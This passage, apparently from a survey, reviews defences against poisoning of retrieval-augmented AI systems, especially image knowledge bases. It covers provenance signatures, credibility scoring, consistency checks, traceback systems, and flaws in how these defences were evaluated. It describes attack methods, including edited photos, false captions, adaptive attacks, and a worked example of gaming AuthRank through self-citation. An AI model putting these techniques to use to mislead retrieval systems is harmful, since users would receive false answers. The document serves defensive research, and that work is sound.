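The methods described so far use existing models without changing them. *VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead trains a vision-language model to assess every retrieved entry before answering. The model summarises each entry, explains whether it helps with the question, draws a conclusion from the helpful entries and then gives its answer.

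For training, the researchers took about 10,000 examples from WebQA, with an average of five entries each, of which about two were helpful. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and people checked those that disagreed with WebQA's own labels. A short first stage, using 15% of the data, taught the model the format. In the second stage, the model wrote several responses to each question, and training made the better ones more likely according to three rewards:

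- The format reward is 1 if the response follows the template and 0 if it does not.
- The helpfulness reward is the share of entries that the model labels correctly.
- The conclusion reward is the share of entries that the conclusion treats consistently with the model's own labels, citing those it called helpful and leaving out the others.

GRPO, the usual form of this training, adds the rewards together and applies the total to the whole response, so a good assessment and a poor conclusion in the same response get the same mediocre signal. The researchers' version, Partial-GRPO, applies the helpfulness reward only to the assessments and the conclusion reward only to the conclusion. None of the three rewards depends on whether the final answer is right.

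The main test used 858 WebQA questions. The researchers started each question with its helpful entries, then added up to five unhelpful ones. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Untrained, none added | Untrained, five added | Trained, none added | Trained, five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.8 | 37.3 | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 51.8 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
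| InternVL3-8B | 62.3 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 60.4 |

Training roughly halved the loss from unhelpful entries for InternVL3 and cut it by more for the other two models. With five unhelpful entries, Partial-GRPO scored between 1.4 and 4.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. Sun and colleagues report an "accuracy degradation rate" of 42.45% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL and 10.43% after training. These figures match the total points lost over the five steps rather than a rate. The average loss per step was 8.5 points before training and 2.1 after.

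Training helped less consistently when a retriever chose the entries. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 40.0 to 47.2 with 15 entries but lowered it from 37.6 to 33.9 with two. Many multimodal systems pass only a few entries to the model, so training might improve their accuracy little or even reduce it.

The added entries that Sun and colleagues call harmful are genuine WebQA items that do not help with the question. They are retrieval errors, not deliberate poison. In one example, the question is whether an Estonian kannel and an Irish bouzouki have the same number of strings, and an unhelpful entry shows a violin. The model learns to recognise that a violin is irrelevant, but not to recognise a picture of a bouzouki with the wrong number of strings.

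This training should help against the irrelevant photos that Ju and colleagues used to displace evidence, if some genuine evidence remains. It could make matters worse when a false entry answers the question. A listing with the false claim that Branch chairs come only in white is the kind of entry the model has learned to label helpful, and the conclusion reward then encourages the model to cite it. Adding poisoned entries to the training data and labelling them unhelpful would help only if they differed from genuine ones in some way the model could detect.

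## Checking where an entry came from and whether it is true

A false listing for a Branch chair can look exactly like a true one, so a model that examines only the entry may be unable to tell which it is. The defences in this section use information from outside the entry, such as who supplied it, whether its image has a valid signature, whether it matches other sources, and which answers users have complained about.

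Developers often use the term "source verification" for three different questions: who supplied an entry, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is true. Suppose a seller photographs a white Branch chair with a camera that signs its pictures, then uploads the untouched file with the false caption "available only in white". The shop can identify the seller's account, and the signature shows that the pixels are as the camera recorded them. The signature doesn't cover the caption, which the seller typed into the shop's form. Even if the seller had signed the caption too, that signature would show only that the seller had made the claim.

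The reverse is also common. An anonymous, cropped and recompressed photo may have a perfectly accurate caption.

### Controlling who can write to the knowledge base

An operator can most easily establish who supplied an entry when it arrives. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attackers partly by their capabilities (NIST, 2025), and admission controls limit those capabilities directly. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists dynamic access control among the defences that act on a system's input.

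Write permissions work best if they separate adding an entry from editing one. If only Branch can edit the captions on its product pages, a rival cannot overwrite them. The rival can still add a new listing that mentions Branch, so the shop might also restrict which accounts' entries the model can use to answer questions about Branch products. A limit on new entries per account would make it harder to plant five entries for one question, though an attacker could open several accounts.

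A review rule keeps new material out of search until a person or a model has approved it. Reviewers can catch crude fakes, but the medical students who looked for altered reports missed many. An organisation with limited staff could review only first uploads from new accounts and caption changes to frequently retrieved entries.

An audit log records each change, the account that made it, the time, and the old and new content. A versioned knowledge base also keeps searchable copies of its earlier states. An operator who doubts an answer can ask the same question using last week's version. If the answer differs, the operator can compare the two sets of retrieved entries to see which are new or changed.

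These controls are much weaker for material copied from the web, because the operator doesn't decide who can write on Wikipedia or Reddit. A log can record that a trusted account made a change without showing that someone had stolen its password. The attack studies all start with the poisoned entry already in the knowledge base, so they don't measure how many poisoned entries these controls would keep out.

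### Scoring the credibility of sources

Once the operator knows where entries come from, the system can prefer some sources to others. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) scores text documents with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links they receive. The paper applies this method to reports on computer attacks, where a false report may be fluent and describe a threat too new for anyone to check.

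These reports seldom cite one another explicitly, so a language model infers the links. It compares two documents on similar subjects and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. That rating becomes the weight of a citation from the later document to the earlier one. With n documents, each one's score is

score = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × sum, over the documents that cite it, of (citing document's score × share of its citation weight that goes to this document)

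The system then lowers the scores of old documents and adds the average score of the author's earlier work. For each question, it uses similarity to retrieve twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest authority. The generator also receives the scores and is instructed to take them into account.

On a set of web search questions with one to five poisoned documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset has no authors or dates, so the test could not use author credibility or the adjustment for age. Dates also normally determine which of two documents cites the other, and Jia and colleagues do not explain how they decided this without dates.

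They also tested the system on five questions about known hacking groups, with ten poisoned passages for each, in a collection of about 300 excerpts. It answered four correctly. The best genuine sources for those four questions scored 0.85 to 0.94, and the best poisoned ones 0.25 to 0.33. For the fifth, the system retrieved only poisoned passages, all with low scores, and declined to answer.

In another example, an attacker publishes a blog post calling a web domain harmless, then uses the domain in an attack. The ordinary system repeated the claim, while the one with AuthRank replied that it did not know. That answer is better here, but AuthRank would also give a low score to a true first report from an unknown author. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens.

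They also assumed an attacker who does not know about the scoring. An attacker who does know could outrank a genuine report, as this invented example shows. Two documents cite only the genuine report. If the attacker adds one document that nobody cites, the formula gives it 0.04 and the genuine report 0.10. If the attacker instead adds five documents, four of which cite only the fifth, the fifth scores 0.08 and the genuine report 0.05. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small group of verified authors, which would make such self-citation less useful.

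Images do not continue one another's arguments, so the citation network could include them only through captions or other text. Author credibility should be easier to apply to images. A shop could score sellers on their earlier listings and apply the score to both photo and caption. Honest new sellers would start at a disadvantage, and a patient attacker could build up a good record before posting poisoned listings.

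### Combining reliability with agreement

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use source reliability together with a comparison of the retrieved passages. Their main method has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately. The system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradiction.
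3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The language model writes the final answer from the passages in that set.

Unlike RobustRAG, this method gives the model the original passages for its final answer, which helps preserve detail. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained instructions to give a false answer.

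| Defence | No attack | First-ranked passage attacked | Tenth-ranked passage attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced performance on clean data in this test. Shen and colleagues write that results followed similar trends when the attack planted false facts instead of instructions.

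For larger sets, the defence draws 20 samples of two passages each, choosing reliable passages more often, and then searches for the largest consistent set of answers among the samples. With 50 passages, each passage was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. At these settings, a poisoned passage would appear in at least one sample about 99% of the time if it ranked first and about 2% of the time if it ranked last. With Mistral-7B on recent news questions, accuracy was 72% without an attack, 72% when the last passage was poisoned, and 54% when the first was poisoned.

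The method comes with a proof that the chance of selecting any malicious passage shrinks towards zero as the number of retrieved passages grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. In a multimodal system that retrieves three entries, a fifth is less than one entry, so the proof does not cover even one poisoned entry. If the checker never made a mistake, the method would tolerate malicious passages as long as they made up less than half of those retrieved.

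The contradiction check could work on images, because it compares written answers. If two photos show a rooster with four toes and an edited one shows five, the answer from the edited photo contradicts the other two, and the check removes that photo. Like voting, the check would work poorly on questions with several right answers.

Using rank as a sign of reliability would not carry over safely to the multimodal systems described here. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where search companies have spent decades making it hard for unreliable pages to reach the top. In these multimodal systems, rank depends on embedding similarity, which the attacker can raise with a copied photo or a well-chosen caption. Preferring higher-ranked entries would then favour the poisoned one. An image system would need a separate measure of reliability, such as whether the entry came from a verified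 account.

Even a good measure would have limited influence in the main method, which uses it only to break ties. If Branch's own page lists black and grey and two unknown sellers both claim only white, the method chooses the sellers' claim because they form the larger consistent set. The sampling version would suit this case better, because the operator could give Branch's page most of the weight.

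### Signed provenance for images

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. The main standard for images comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its Content Credentials attach a manifest to the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI.

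The camera or editing program computes a hash of the image, puts it in the manifest with the other statements, and signs the result with a private key. A validator recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone has changed the protected part of the image or the manifest, the check should fail.

The C2PA standard does not cover truth. According to its specification, *Content Credentials*, validation establishes only that the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, also states that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". How much readers should believe the content depends on how much they trust the signer.

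Coverage is growing but incomplete. The Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera with built-in credentials in October 2023. Adobe includes them in its Creative Cloud programs, some image generators attach them to their output, and browsers and platforms are adding ways to check them. These sources include no estimate of the share of online images that have credentials, which is the figure an operator would most need.

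Images also lose their credentials easily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip credentials. C2PA acknowledges in its security notes that it does not prevent someone from removing a manifest completely. An attacker who edits a signed rooster photo can therefore delete the broken credential and upload an image that looks like any other unsigned one.

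*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deterring people from removing credentials would require treating missing credentials as suspicious, which makes sense only if all genuine content has them. Few knowledge bases meet that condition. If 5% of a shop's genuine photos arrived with credentials intact (an invented figure), rejecting photos without them would discard 95% of the genuine ones.

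One remedy is to hide an identification number in the pixels as an invisible watermark and store a copy of the manifest elsewhere. If the file loses its manifest, a validator reads the number and fetches the copy. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising way to get reliable results. The method helps only with images whose maker added the watermark, and an attacker using an open image-editing model has no reason to add one.

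For a knowledge base, credentials are more useful as positive evidence. Branch could sign its product photos and descriptions, and the shop could give entries with Branch's signature more weight on questions about Branch. The shop should validate each file on arrival and store the result, because its own software may later shrink or recompress the image, which would invalidate the signature. The image purification described earlier would also invalidate it.

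### When a valid credential is misleading

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the C2PA specifications and tested products that use them. They conclude that the system does not yet meet its own security goals and is unfit for uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

In one case, a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one Adobe checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

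Other parts of a credential can be wrong even when the image is intact. The researchers replaced the trusted timestamp on one file without detection. They also changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which stores it in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

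An operator could avoid some of these problems by running its own strict validator that checks for revoked certificates and ignores unprotected details such as location. Storing the validation result when an entry arrives would help with credentials that later expire. Neither measure would detect a signing device that somebody had misused before its maker found out. Young and colleagues argue that ordinary offline cameras cannot give high-confidence provenance without secure hardware for the signing keys. The version of the standard released in January 2026 lets certificates show how secure the signing device is, so an operator could require a high level, though this would reduce coverage further.

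Young and colleagues also describe reversal attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. If a shop rejected every image whose credential mentioned AI, an attacker might be able to use that rule to get a genuine photo rejected. A record of which part of the image changed would be a better basis for a decision than the AI label alone.

### Inspecting the image and checking its claims

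Most images have no credentials, so an operator may have to look for signs of editing in the image itself. Liang and colleagues tested this on 180 of their realistically edited photos using TruFor, a 2023 model that detects and locates image forgeries. TruFor scores each image and flags those above 0.5. The average score was 0.11, and TruFor flagged seven photos (3.89%).

One possible reason is that the editing model regenerates the whole picture, including the parts that are supposed to stay the same, so there may be no visible boundary between original and altered regions for a forgery detector to find. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used only one detector, at its default threshold. A lower threshold would catch more edits, but they report no scores for the unedited originals, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

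The second defence checked a caption that GPT-5.4 wrote for each poisoned image. One tool looked for jailbreaks (text designed to make a model break its rules), and another model checked the caption's claims on the web. Together these steps blocked 41 of the 180 captions, or 22.78%. The jailbreak check probably contributed little, since an automatic caption of a rooster contains no instructions. Some of the blocks may have been false alarms that the original photos would also have caused.

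If the image and text checks had flagged no photos in common, using both would have blocked 27%. The same text checks stopped every sample of the attack in *PoisonedEye*. They also often blocked Ha and colleagues' false pairs, because these contain the false claim as text.

The edited photos pass because the fact-check covers only the caption, which rarely mentions the altered detail. The check finishes before the user's question directs the generator to that detail, in this case the rooster's foot.

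A system could instead run the check after retrieval, when it knows the question. It would ask a model how many toes the rooster in the retrieved photo has, turn the reply into a claim, and search for evidence on that claim. This would require at least one more model call and a web search for each query. It might work for the number of toes on a rooster, which many sources give. It would not help with the colour of a door in a photo of somebody's house, because the web probably has no evidence about it. Edits to signs misled generators 79% of the time. For these edits, a program that reads text in images might extract the altered words for a fact-checker before anyone asked a question. Liang and colleagues tested neither approach.

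Fact-checking also depends on outside evidence that is more reliable than the entry. If the checker found the false blog post in Jia and colleagues' example, it would count the post as support. There may be no outside evidence for a hospital's own scans.

Liang and colleagues tested retrieving three images instead of one on a separate sample of 180 cases in which the poisoned image ranked first. Average attack success fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The drop was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, from 71.7% to 60.6%, and smallest for Qwen3.5, from 67.2% to 63.9%. The two extra images came from a collection of everyday photos, so most of them probably did not show the relevant detail. Two genuine photos of that detail, such as a rooster's foot, might have helped considerably more.

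### Tracing a wrong answer back to its entry

Some poisoned entries will get past every check and produce a false answer. The operator then needs to find them, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics for this purpose. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system retrieves the top five texts for the user's question.
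2. For each text, it asks a language model whether that text encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
3. It removes the texts that the model labels "Yes" and searches again.
4. It stops when the top results contain only texts that the model considers harmless.

The search follows the retriever's ranking because only a high-ranked text could have caused the error. This avoids checking millions of entries.

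The researchers tested 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets, with five poisoned texts per question. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. A simpler method that had the generator explain which texts it had used was right 83% to 100% of the time.

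They also tested attackers who knew the defence. In one attack, each poisoned text ended with a claim that it would lead the model to the correct answer. In another, the text included the correct answer as a disguise. Accuracy stayed at 96% or above, and the system missed at most 4.7% of poisoned texts.

These results depend on someone noticing that the answer is wrong. A shopper who is told that Branch chairs come only in white may buy another brand without questioning the answer. The attack can keep working until a user recognises the error and complains, and in medicine the harm may occur before then.

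The complaint also has to be right, because step 2 doesn't check whether the reported answer is true. If a rival reported the correct answer "black and grey" as an error, the system would identify the genuine product page as the cause and remove it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case, since they used only answers that matched the attacker's. An operator should have a person confirm the error before deleting anything. Some errors come from the generator's training. To identify these, the researchers ask the question again after the removals and conclude that there was no attack if the same wrong answer returns.

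All of these tests used text, but the method should suit images fairly well. The judge would be a vision-language model that receives the question, the entry's image and caption, and the wrong answer. For an edited rooster photo, the question would direct the judge to the foot, which the captioning step misses. RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that seek any wrong answer rather than a specific one, so it probably cannot trace Ju and colleagues' irrelevant photos, since none of their captions encourages the reply "Unknown".

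### Raising an alarm before the answer appears

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system intended to detect poisoning without needing a complaint. TRACE looks for words that have an unusually strong influence on the model in several retrieved texts at once. It measures a word's influence by how much a small change to the word's embedding would change the probability that the model continues with "Yes, the answer is:".

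TRACE takes the five most influential words from each text, leaving out common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. It keeps the phrases that appear in several texts, then repeats the measurement with each phrase as the expected answer. If the same influential words still recur, it raises an alarm. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE found part of that answer for about 90% of attacked questions on two datasets and more than 70% on HotpotQA.

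At that setting it detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three small models, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% with the same models. It was also faster, taking about one second per question on two of the models, compared with five to nine seconds for RAGForensics. RAGForensics did somewhat worse here than in its own tests, probably because the judge models were smaller.

TRACE's false alarms make its detection rates look less impressive. At a more balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 13% of clean questions. If ten out of 10,000 questions were under attack, it would raise about nine true alarms and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen before a closer check.

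Like GuardRAG, TRACE can flag genuine agreement as an attack. The researchers collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of tests on them.

TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot run on a commercial model that returns only text. It also relies on several texts repeating the same answer, so it may miss a single poisoned text. Many multimodal attacks, including the false captions and the edited photos, use only one entry per question. Extending the method to images would require measuring the influence of image patches and deciding when patches from two different photos express the same answer, which is much harder than matching words.

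### Removing what the search finds

Finding one poisoned entry is a good reason to look for others. If the operator has kept an audit log, it shows which account supplied the entry and what else that account added or changed. The operator can then check those entries, restore overwritten captions from earlier versions, and ask the affected questions again. Without a log, the operator may find each poisoned entry only after a separate complaint.

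Operators have to delete every copy of an entry, including the stored embedding, any automatic caption and any saved answers. Tran and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers from a company's files, exposed content from a confidential document that the company had supposedly deleted. That case concerned privacy, but a poisoned entry that survives the same way could keep causing false answers after the operator believes it is gone.

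## How far the existing tests can be relied on

The published tests show that several defences fail, but they do not show how well the others would protect a multimodal system from a determined attacker. Most researchers tried their defence against only a few kinds of attack, usually ones that predate it. Each team also chose its own questions, models and definition of success, so the figures rarely measure the same thing.

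### Which defences have faced which attacks

The table groups the defences from earlier sections by method. "Images" means researchers have measured the method's effect on that kind of attack in a test with images, and "text only" means they have measured it only in text systems. Both labels apply whether or not the defence worked.

| Defence | False claim, ordinary image | False claim, copied query photo | False claim, perturbed image | Realistic edit | Irrelevant photos, true captions |
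|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and feature squeezing | Images | Untested | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Image-caption similarity | Images | Untested | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Outlier filters and similarity cut-offs | Text only | Untested | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Relevance check by a second model | Images | Untested | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Rewording the question | Images | Images | Images | Untested | Images |
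| Exact duplicate removal | Untested | Images | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Cleaning or compressing images | Untested | Images | Images | Untested | Images |
| Searching by photo or question alone | Untested | Images | Images | Untested | Images |
| Retriever training (DSPrompt) | Untested | Untested | Images | Untested | Untested |
| Retrieving more entries | Text only | Untested | Images | Images | Untested |
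| Voting on separate answers | Text only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Clustering or attention filters on retrieved text | Text only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Choosing which evidence to trust | Images | Untested | Images | Images | Untested |
| Forgery detection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Images | Untested |
| Checking the claims in captions | Images | Untested | Untested | Images | Untested |
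| Source credibility and tracing | Text only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Signed provenance | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Eleven of the 17 methods have been tested against perturbed images, but only four against realistic edits and three against irrelevant photos with true captions. No defence has been shown to reliably stop realistic edits in a system that answers from images. Some of the best results, including those for voting and for tracing wrong answers, come entirely from tests on text.

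The results in the row for choosing which evidence to trust are weaker than they look, because Eletter and colleagues tested without retrieval and did not give the selector the images. They also did not design their computed patches to match a query.

Researchers have so far worked more on attacks than on defences. Of the literature on retrieval system security that Mu and colleagues surveyed, 28.4% concerned data poisoning attacks and 14.9% concerned general defence frameworks. Edemacu and Shokri call defence against multimodal poisoning underexplored.

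There seems to be no evidence for video or audio. Liang and colleagues describe both as unexplored, and two searches of the research archive arXiv found no studies of poisoned video or audio entries or of defences against them.

### Tests with attacks older than the defence

Attackers design a poisoned entry to reach the top-k and mislead the generator, and they disguise it only against the checks they know about. Any other unusual feature of the entry is a side effect that they had no reason to remove. A new defence that looks for such a feature can do very well against existing attacks, even if an attacker could easily remove the feature. A similarity cut-off, for example, might catch all of Ha and colleagues' perturbed images but miss those of an attacker who expected the cut-off.

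Choudhary and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on text systems were easy to detect because their designers had not tried to make them stealthy. Their own filter did much worse against an attack they had built to evade it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write poisoned texts. The training favours texts that still work after a system has preprocessed, reranked or paraphrased them.

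Few multimodal defences have faced an attack adapted to them:

- Shereen and colleagues adapted their poisoned pages to a judge model and to a system that retrieves five pages, which greatly weakened the first defence and, with CLIP, the second.
- Edemacu and Shokri chose captions that would pass an image-caption similarity check.
- The team behind *PoisonedEye* adapted its attack to RoCLIP. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, that team found that RoCLIP lowered the adapted attack's success by only 38.11%. A modified form of RoCLIP did better in their own test on Places365.

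The final tests of DSPrompt apparently included no such attack. None of the studies described here adapted an attack to image purification, to Field-Selector or to a forgery detector.

A failed adaptive attack is not strong evidence for a defence either, because the attack may be poor. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three attacks designed to evade the defences of a text system that answers questions about building rules. None did better than the ordinary attack. But one had succeeded in only 1 of 96 runs with no defence active, and in a later batch only one of the three attacks faced the layer it was meant to evade. As useful precautions, the researchers tried the attacks on the undefended system first and fixed their decision rule before the run.

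### Earlier defences under common conditions

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks on text systems, using the same retriever, generator and sets of 100 target questions. For multimodal systems, it compared attacks but not defences. The table averages its text-system results on Natural Questions over the seven attacks that plant a specific false answer.

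| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% |
| Rewording the question | 79% | 12% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 14% |
| AstuteRAG (reconciles passages with the model's knowledge) | 52% | 40% |
| InstructRAG (prompts for critical reading) | 50% | 45% |
| RobustRAG (votes on separate answers) | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG (clusters passages and uses the model's knowledge) | 4% | 71% |

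The perplexity filter and rewording did not help, which fits the results with images. TrustRAG did best by a wide margin, but Zhurekbay and colleagues found it much less effective than RobustRAG.

Some attacks also did much worse than their inventors had reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues faithfully reproduced BadRAG and Phantom, which are meant to make a system refuse questions containing a trigger phrase, but the attacks succeeded 35% and 0% of the time, respectively, on Natural Questions. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence for a defence only if the same attack works without that defence.

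Because Phantom failed, its results happen to show how much the defences themselves reduce accuracy. The undefended system never retrieved Phantom's poisoned texts and answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 98% with InstructRAG, 84% with RobustRAG, 82% with TrustRAG and 69% with rewording. Phantom is designed to make the system refuse to answer, so the benchmark counted refusals as successful attacks and recorded success rates of 30% with rewording and 14% with RobustRAG. The defences themselves probably caused most of these refusals.

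The amount of true evidence in the knowledge base mattered as much as most of the defences. PoisonedRAG is a widely used attack that plants false passages for chosen questions. One version succeeded 62% of the time on the original Natural Questions. With no defence, its success rate fell to 11% when the researchers added more texts with correct answers, and to 3% when they added a larger number. Poisoning tests on MultimodalQA use questions with a single correct image-caption pair, so they may overstate the danger to a knowledge base that repeats its facts.

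### What counts as a successful attack

The scoring rule probably explains part of the disagreement about TrustRAG. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same saved answers in two ways. Text matching counted any mention of the attacker's answer as a successful attack, while a model judge counted only responses that endorsed it. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage per question, text matching found 60 successful attacks both with and without TrustRAG. The judge found 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

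Dahal and Xiong read the 20 responses in which the attacker's answer appeared only when TrustRAG was on. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. Zhurekbay and colleagues used text matching, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues used a model judge.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, text matching counted 46 successful attacks on TrustRAG and 42 on a version of RobustRAG, while the judge counted 7 and 20. Dahal and Xiong had adapted both defences to a common set-up, so these figures do not exactly measure the original versions. Text matching also found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA responses before any poisoning.

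A model judge can also be unreliable. Of 95 responses that people had labelled, it gave no clear verdict on 26 and matched the human labels on 64 of the other 69. It gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so the test doesn't show how many useful answers are lost by using TrustRAG.

The same kind of reversal occurs in tests with images. Ju and colleagues used shared poisoned photos to attack whole categories of questions. The attack was more successful against CLIP (48.2%) than SigLIP (37.7%) when measured by text matching, but slightly more successful against SigLIP (45.7%) than CLIP (44.2%) when judged by a model.

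Other multimodal studies differ even in what they set out to count:

| Work | Entries searched | Given to the generator | Questions | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 481,782 on InfoSeek | 3 entries | 50 per dataset | A model judges that the answer matches the attacker's |
| Ju and colleagues | 481,782 | 3 entries | 1,000 | Any wrong answer, on questions the system got right only with retrieval |
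| Liang and colleagues | 1,000 to 30,000 | 1 image | 1,260 | A model judges that the answer matches the attacker's |
| Liu, Lai and colleagues | Up to 2 million | Captions only | 50 on InfoSeek | The answer matches the attacker's text |
| Shereen and colleagues | 1,000 pages | 1 or 5 pages | 5 runs per single-question attack | Similarity to the attacker's text |
| Eletter and colleagues | None, evidence supplied | 5 texts and 1 image | 110 | Support from trusted evidence |

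In their filter tests, Yang and colleagues counted a success as soon as a poisoned entry reached the top-k, whatever the generator then wrote.

The same attack on the same dataset can have very different success rates in different tests. On InfoSeek without a defence, Liu and colleagues' perturbed images succeeded 90% of the time on average in their own tests, but only 60% of the time in the DSPrompt tests. The lower figure is based on 50 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the DSPrompt tests, Liu, Lai and colleagues used a small open generator, gave it only the captions, and told it to reply "insufficient context" if none of the documents was relevant. Any of these choices could have lowered the rate.

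For the same reason, DSPrompt's results against this attack cannot show whether it is better than image purification, which Liu and colleagues tested on OVEN. Comparing percentage reductions would not solve the problem, because when a generator already resists the easier attacks, the defence has a different set of cases to stop.

### How the set-up affects the result

A small knowledge base makes poisoned entries easier to retrieve. With CLIP as the retriever, Liang and colleagues' edited photos ranked first for 89% of questions when the knowledge base held 1,000 everyday photos, but for 67% when it held 30,000. Many working systems would hold far more entries, and more of them would concern the subject of the question.

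Whether a filter works at all can depend on how many entries are poisoned. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for an unusual gap or spread in the similarity scores of the five retrieved passages. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, each detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when there was one poisoned passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five. Five poisoned passages can fill all the retrieved places, leaving no genuine passages to compare them with.

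Ordinary retrieval settings also affect attack success. When Ju and colleagues reused their InfoSeek photos on WebQA, attacks succeeded 49% to 69% of the time if the system represented entries by their images alone, but 2% to 14% of the time if captions had half the weight. On InfoSeek, however, giving images less weight also made the system retrieve the right evidence less often.

Good defences are hard to tell apart in small samples. If a defence stopped every attack in a 50-question test, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Questions that share poisoned entries add less information than independent ones, because one badly made entry can fail on all of them. Dahal and Xiong allowed for this in their confidence intervals by grouping questions that shared passages.

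Many of the image tests used small or old generators, such as LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini. Generators can differ a good deal in how well they resist false text. Among the ten language models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared, Claude was markedly more resistant than the others.

Liang and colleagues tested the newest generators, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6. When given the poisoned image directly, each of the six models gave the attacker's answer to 68% to 73% of questions. Better vision may not help against this attack, since a model that reads pictures accurately will also read the false detail correctly. None of the studies described here tested the leading models released in autumn 2026, so it is unknown whether those would be better at choosing between conflicting entries.

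### What a sound test would include

A fair comparison would give every defence the same poisoned entries, knowledge base, retriever and generator. Dahal and Xiong's procedure is a good starting point. For each question, they save four answers, from clean and from poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. Comparing these shows the false answers a defence introduces as well as those it prevents, and other researchers can later rescore the saved answers by a different rule. With this procedure, they found that one defence, a prompt telling Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%.

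The shared attacks should include realistic edits and irrelevant photos, since so few defences have been tested against them. The testers should then build a new attack against each finished defence, using full knowledge of how it works, and report how well that attack works with the defence turned off.

Clean accuracy, false positives and added delay should be measured in the same runs as the attack success rate. A system that answered every question with "I don't know" would stop all attacks that plant a false answer, and only its clean accuracy would show that it was useless.

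Test questions need to be chosen as carefully as the attacks. Each generator should first try every question without evidence, because another model's failure is a poor guide to whether it will fail too. Liang and colleagues labelled questions hard if two particular models had both failed them, but GPT-5.4 answered 28% of these correctly without evidence. Their hard questions still test the use of images well, since the six generators averaged 21% correct without evidence and 74% with the genuine photo. A further run with captions but no images would identify questions that can be answered from the text alone.

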